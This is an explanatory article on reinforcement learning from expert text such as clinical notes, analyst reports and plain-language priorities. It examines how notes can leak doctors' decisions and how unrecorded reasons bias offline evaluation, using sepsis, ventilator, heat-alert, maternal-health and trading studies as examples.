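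The proof also assumes the payoffs are fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover tasks like the one with the key and the door, where each action changes the situation the agent faces next. In such tasks, a learner can still compare estimated long-term values, but without this guarantee. EDGE did this when it chose between its own action and a hand-tuned controller's.

The most serious problem arises when advisers share a mistake, as experts with the same training or copies of one language model might. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved a tighter bound on regret, which falls as the advisers agree more. But regret here measures only how much worse the system does than the best adviser. If all ten reports recommend the same wrong drug for every patient, the system will prescribe it each time and have zero regret.

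## What happens with real expert reports?

Most of the learners described so far could test advice by ignoring it and seeing what happened. A hospital can't risk harming patients to find out whether a doctor's note was right, so a treatment policy usually has to learn offline, from recorded situations, actions and outcomes, without choosing any actions itself during training.

Unlike a game manual, which applies to every game, a clinical note concerns one patient on one day, and it mixes observation with recommendation. An intensive care doctor might write, "Blood pressure still falling after two litres of fluid. Looks worse than the monitor suggests. Start noradrenaline." The first sentence repeats a measurement that the hospital's database already holds. The second is a judgement that may appear nowhere else. The third is the doctor's decision to give a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood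 pressure.

Other experts write in much the same way. A weather forecaster's discussion combines temperatures with an opinion about which computer model to trust, and perhaps a view on whether to warn the public. An analyst's report combines a company's accounts with an opinion of its managers and a recommendation to buy or sell.

### When the note contains the decision

A system that reads the doctor's decision in the note can predict that decision without learning anything about treatment. Suppose there are two drugs, only one is right for each patient, and doctors pick the right one 70% of the time. If every note names the chosen drug, a system that copies the name from the note matches the doctors' choice in every case and is right in 70% of them.

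A second system ignores the notes and is right 80% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the doctors'. It agrees with them when both are right (0.8 × 0.7) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.3), which is 62% of cases. The copier scores higher on agreement, 100% to 62%, although it treats fewer patients correctly.

This matters for a liver cancer study that attracted attention in August 2026. Yesil Science's *AI predicts liver cancer treatments using medical notes* (2026) reported that the unformatted text in patients' charts was the most valuable tool for choosing a therapy. The study, Feng, Liu and colleagues' *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Hepatocellular Carcinoma Treatment Strategy Selection* (2025), supports a narrower conclusion.

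The researchers trained a model on 1,043 patients to predict which of five treatments each one had received. Its inputs were structured data, such as laboratory values, and vectors representing medical histories and radiology reports. They scored it by ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a patient who received a treatment above one who did not. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The model averaged 0.84 in cross-validation and 0.77 on a separate group of 55 patients.

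These figures measure agreement with doctors. An analysis of the model's inputs found that the text strongly influenced its predictions, but that would also happen if the text revealed the doctors' decision, as a history beginning "admitted for resection" would. The abstract doesn't mention removing such phrases. It also gives no figure for what the text added, because it compares the model with "established benchmarks", not with the same model without text. Socioeconomic factors also had a strong influence, so the model may have partly learned what patients could afford.

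Researchers can remove the decision from the notes before training. *GRACE* (2025), which predicts where a patient should receive care, instructed annotators to mark phrases that reveal the decision, such as "Send to ward" and "To be seen in a week". They also had to mark less obvious phrases, such as "Beds not available at present", which shows that the doctor wanted to admit the patient. "Patient is requesting admission" doesn't reveal the decision, because it shows only what the patient wanted.

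Another option is to stop treating the doctor's choice as the correct answer. *CLARITY* (2025), which presents a system for planning brain tumour treatment, reports how often the system matches the recorded treatment but notes that this treatment was one of several reasonable choices. Two medical experts also reviewed 40 cases, each with the system's recommendation and the treatment actually given, without being told which was which. This kind of comparison can identify recommendations that other doctors consider better than the original doctor's choice.

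### When past records are the only test

To claim that a policy chooses treatments better than the doctors did, researchers have to estimate from the records what would have happened to patients under different treatment. Those estimates can be wrong if doctors had reasons for their choices that nobody wrote down.

Suppose 200 patients look identical in the database, but doctors at the bedside can see that 100 are mildly ill and 100 severely ill. Aggressive treatment lowers the risk of death in both groups, but doctors give it mostly to the severely ill.

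| Patients | Treatment | Number | Risk of death | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | Aggressive | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| Mildly ill | Standard | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| Severely ill | Aggressive | 80 | 40% | 32 |
| Severely ill | Standard | 20 | 50% | 10 |

In the records, 33 of the 100 patients who had aggressive treatment died, compared with 18 of the 100 who had standard treatment. A learner without data on severity will therefore rate standard treatment as safer and predict that 18% of patients would die if everyone received it. In fact, 30% would die if everyone had standard treatment, compared with 22.5% if everyone had aggressive treatment.

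In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), Liu, Greenstein and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Sicker patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, get more treatment and die more often, so the learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment.

Notes could reduce this bias. If the note contains "looks worse than the monitor suggests", the learner can separate mildly ill patients from severely ill ones and compare patients of similar severity. But the same note may also contain the doctor's decision, and a policy trained on the whole note may learn to copy it. Discarding the notes would prevent this but lose the doctor's reasons. Researchers could remove only the decision, although a reason such as "too unstable to wait" can reveal it by itself.

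Two common estimators show how researchers work from past records. Fitted Q-evaluation, or FQE, repeatedly adjusts its action values towards

r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′)

using recorded steps. This resembles Q-learning, except that it averages over the actions the new policy would take instead of choosing the best one. Importance sampling relies on the actual outcomes of patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would, and gives those patients more weight. The number of useful patients can shrink quickly. If a policy makes one definite choice each time and matches the doctors' choice in 80% of decisions, independently, it matches all 18 decisions for only 1.8% of patients, or 36 out of 2,000.

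Neither method can correct for a reason that is missing from the data. Feng and colleagues avoided the problem only because they didn't estimate how patients would fare under the model's choices.

### Sepsis treatment with and without notes

In *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026) trained sepsis policies with different kinds of text. Their main data were 15,415 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. They also used 32,837 stays from its successor, MIMIC-IV. The policy chose one of three levels of fluid and one of three levels of vasopressor every four hours for up to three days. The reward was +1 if the patient survived and −1 if they died.

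The table shows the policies' values, as estimated by FQE.

| Text supplied | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.574 | 0.606 |
| Radiology and microbiology reports | 0.596 | 0.634 |
| Nursing notes | 0.624 | not available |
| All of these | 0.679 | not available |
| Doctors' actual decisions | 0.528 | 0.521 |

The text accounted for about 70% of the estimated improvement over the doctors on MIMIC-III, but only 25% on MIMIC-IV. The values aren't survival rates. Because 13.2% of the MIMIC-III patients died, the doctors' average reward would be 0.736 without discounting, so their value of 0.528 presumably reflects the discount factor.

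Some of the gain may come from the timing and number of notes rather than their content. The system also tracks when notes appear, how recent they are and how many there are, because staff write more about sicker patients. In a separate comparison, modelling the timing of measurements and notes raised the estimated value from 0.507 to 0.679. A control that kept each note's timing but replaced its content would show how much the content contributed.

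The comparison is also difficult because an estimator for a policy that reads notes normally has to read them too. Adding notes therefore changes both the policy and the estimator, so some of the rise from 0.574 to 0.679 could come from the change in estimator rather than from better care.

Liang and colleagues partly guarded against leaks by using only text timestamped no later than the decision. This prevents the policy from reading about a treatment after it has happened, but a note written at noon can still contain the plan for the afternoon. The gains persisted when the researchers excluded text from a longer period before each decision. They acknowledge that conversations and bedside assessments missing from the records may also have influenced both treatment and survival. The narrow 95% confidence interval for the full policy, 0.673 to 0.686, doesn't account for that source of error.

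### Ventilator settings and repeated notes

More text doesn't always help. In *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*, Weng, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained policies to choose ventilator settings. They used 157,924 notes from 10,125 stays in MIMIC-III. Adding the raw notes to the structured data did not consistently improve the policies.

They suspected repetition, because hospital staff often copy yesterday's note into today's. In their more successful remedy, they compared each note with earlier ones, sentence by sentence, and gave the policy separate vectors for old and new sentences. This raised the estimated value above that of the policy that used only structured data, by 0.27 under FQE and by 0.41 to 0.75 under three other estimators, and all four confidence intervals excluded zero.

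The reward combined improvements in blood oxygen with penalties for forceful settings, and one four-hour period of high oxygen supply reduced it by 0.75. So even the largest gain is equivalent to avoiding about one such period per patient. The study didn't estimate survival. Splitting the notes also gave the policy twice as many numbers describing them, so added capacity might explain part of the gain over raw notes.

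The published example shows how easily a note can reveal a decision. One note records that the patient needed no ventilator changes overnight. The next gives the oxygen level as 40% and the pressure setting as 5, which are two of the three settings the policy chooses. Neither is on the paper's list of structured inputs. Since doctors often leave a ventilator as it is, the notes may have helped partly by revealing the doctors' existing choices. Copying those choices could raise the policy's estimated value if the policy without notes had departed from good practice.

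Weng and colleagues excluded notes written after each interval's cutoff, but the remaining notes can still include current settings or stated plans. They also did not avoid bias from unrecorded reasons. They say their estimates are no substitute for direct evidence of clinical benefit.

In the same example, the policy given raw notes adjusted the ventilator after the notes mentioned planned surgery and a possible transfusion, while the doctor and the other policies did not. Weng and colleagues interpret this as distraction by irrelevant information, which is plausible but again assumes that the doctor was right.

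### Text written from the numbers

Generating the text automatically can keep the decision out of it. *ClinSDT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules to turn each sepsis patient's measurements into short descriptions of overall condition, response to the last treatment and current risks. A small language model converted these descriptions into vectors for the policy. When the policy learned from doctors' recorded choices, the text left out the choice the policy had to predict. But in a second stage of training, the policy learned alternative treatments with better predicted results, and part of the text was based on the treatment the policy had to choose.

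The text therefore doesn't reveal the doctor's current decision, but it also lacks most of what makes a real note useful. Because it is computed from the database, it can't contain a doctor's unrecorded impression and can only present existing numbers in a form that may be easier to learn from.

The evaluation also has problems. The researchers trained a model to forecast how patients respond to treatment, used its forecasts to improve the policy, and tested the policy on simulated patients whose condition evolved according to forecasts. If past records wrongly make aggressive treatment look harmful, the forecasts can carry that error into the training and the test.

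Their policy also received a target for the patient's improvement, taken from what happened to that patient later. Competing policies of the same type got this target too, but policies of other types didn't, so the comparison with those other types is unfair, whatever the text contributed.

Other researchers let an agent practise on artificial cases. *Natural Language Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision-Making in Virtual Patient Simulations* describes an agent that read clinical text, took 75% of the actions its patients needed and avoided over 96% of harmful ones. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) used past records to build an environment in which an agent has to ask for information before recommending a treatment. The trained 8-billion-parameter model earned more reward than GPT-5.2. Trial and error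 is safe in both settings, but the agent learns to provide good care as the simulation defines it.

### Heat alerts and rules in plain language

Public health agencies have a similar problem with experiments, since nobody can withhold heat warnings from a city just to train a policy. Tec, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulator in which an agent decides each day whether to issue an alert. It has a limited number of alerts for the season, and the reward is the reduction in hospital admissions. Their system, RBRL, works in four steps:

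1. A language model reads a description of the day, including the heat index and the number of alerts left, and writes five candidate rules. One example is to issue a warning above 105°F if at least three warnings remain.
2. A small neural network chooses one of the rules.
3. The language model applies the chosen rule and explains the decision.
4. The network learns from the simulator's reward, plus a bonus when the language model judges the rule to be clear and relevant.

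Tec and colleagues measured sample efficiency, which Liang, Weng and Feng and their colleagues did not do in their main results. With 2,000 steps of experience each, the text-based system, RBRL, outperformed PPO on heat alerts and on two tasks of assigning monitoring devices to patients. When PPO was given 100,000 steps, 50 times as many as RBRL, RBRL still did better on heat alerts, but PPO overtook it on both device tasks.

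The heat alert result probably makes RBRL look better than it is, because PPO is known to struggle with that task's limited budget and exploration. Each condition had only three runs. RBRL also needed several language model responses at every step, so 2,000 steps of RBRL could take more compute than 100,000 steps of PPO.

Learning contributed something beyond the language model's own knowledge, since RBRL beat a version in which the language model wrote and followed a rule without any training. RBRL also beat a version that learned to choose among free-form thoughts instead of structured rules. Removing the bonus for clear rules didn't lower the simulator's reward, but it made the rules less informative. In a survey of 40 people, participants preferred RBRL's explanations to those of an ordinary language-model agent.

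No expert wrote these rules, so the experiment doesn't measure what a forecaster's discussion would add, and the text couldn't leak an expert's decision. The simulator also shows the result of whichever action the agent takes, so researchers don't have to judge a policy from other people's choices. But if the simulator's designers estimated the effect of alerts from past alerts, unrecorded reasons for issuing those alerts could still have biased it.

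### Telling a health programme whom to call

In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Health workers can telephone only some of them. The researchers treated this as a restless bandit problem, in which a policy decides whom to call and each mother may start or stop listening to the messages whether or not she gets a call.

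An official could state a priority in English, such as favouring older mothers. Gemini Pro, a language model, turned the priority into a reward function, and the system used it to train a policy in a simulator built from data on 7,668 mothers. The language model then received results showing which groups had benefited, chose the reward function that best fitted the priority and tried to improve it.

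For 16 requests, the researchers wrote the intended reward themselves and used it to score the results. A score of 0 means the policy did no better than calling mothers at random, and 1 means it did as well as a policy trained on the intended reward.

| Reward used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Existing reward, which values all mothers equally | 0.57 |
| Language model's first version | 0.87 |
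| Language model's revised version | 0.93 |

The text here sets the goal, so it isn't advice in the sense used so far. The gain from 0.57 to 0.93 shows that the policy adapted to new priorities, not that the text helped it reach an existing goal sooner. Every policy had the same amount of training, and the main experiments didn't measure sample efficiency.

Revision didn't always improve the reward function itself. For the request to favour older mothers, the intended reward made an engaged mother in the oldest group worth 21 times as much as any other engaged mother. In a published example, the language model's first version made her worth 1.7 times as much, and its revised version only 1.2 times. Vague requests also caused problems. One test request was to favour "technically challenged" mothers. The intended reward favoured those who relied on a husband's or family phone, but one version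 the language model wrote also favoured illiterate mothers and those who preferred evening calls.

The requests contain no past decisions, so the first trap doesn't apply, but the second might. The simulator's probabilities come from real data, and if health workers had mostly called the mothers they were worried about, calls would look less effective than they were. The researchers didn't deploy the system.

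### Analysts' reports and trading

Trading policies face different versions of both traps. A small purchase barely affects a share's price, so past prices show fairly well what a trade would have earned, even if nobody made it. Unrecorded reasons for other people's trades therefore matter much less than a doctor's unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment. This doesn't hold for orders large enough to move the price.

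The greater danger is that the text gives the policy information it would not have had when it made the trade. Suppose an analyst upgrades a share at noon, its price jumps 3% within minutes, and it gains another 0.1% the next day. A test that matches reports to prices by date might let the policy buy at that morning's opening price and credit it with a 3.1% gain. A real trader who bought after the jump would earn 0.1%, perhaps less than the cost of trading.

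A pretrained language model can create the same problem even when every timestamp is correct. If its training data include later news about the company, what looks like an interpretation of the report may be based on that news. Testing only on reports published after the model's training cutoff would avoid this.

A fair baseline would be a policy that receives the analyst's rating as a number. "Buy", "hold" and "sell" are easy to encode, so the full report is worth reading only if its reasoning improves on the rating. Sample efficiency would be especially valuable here because ten years of daily trading give a learner only about 2,500 days of data, and nobody can rerun those years.
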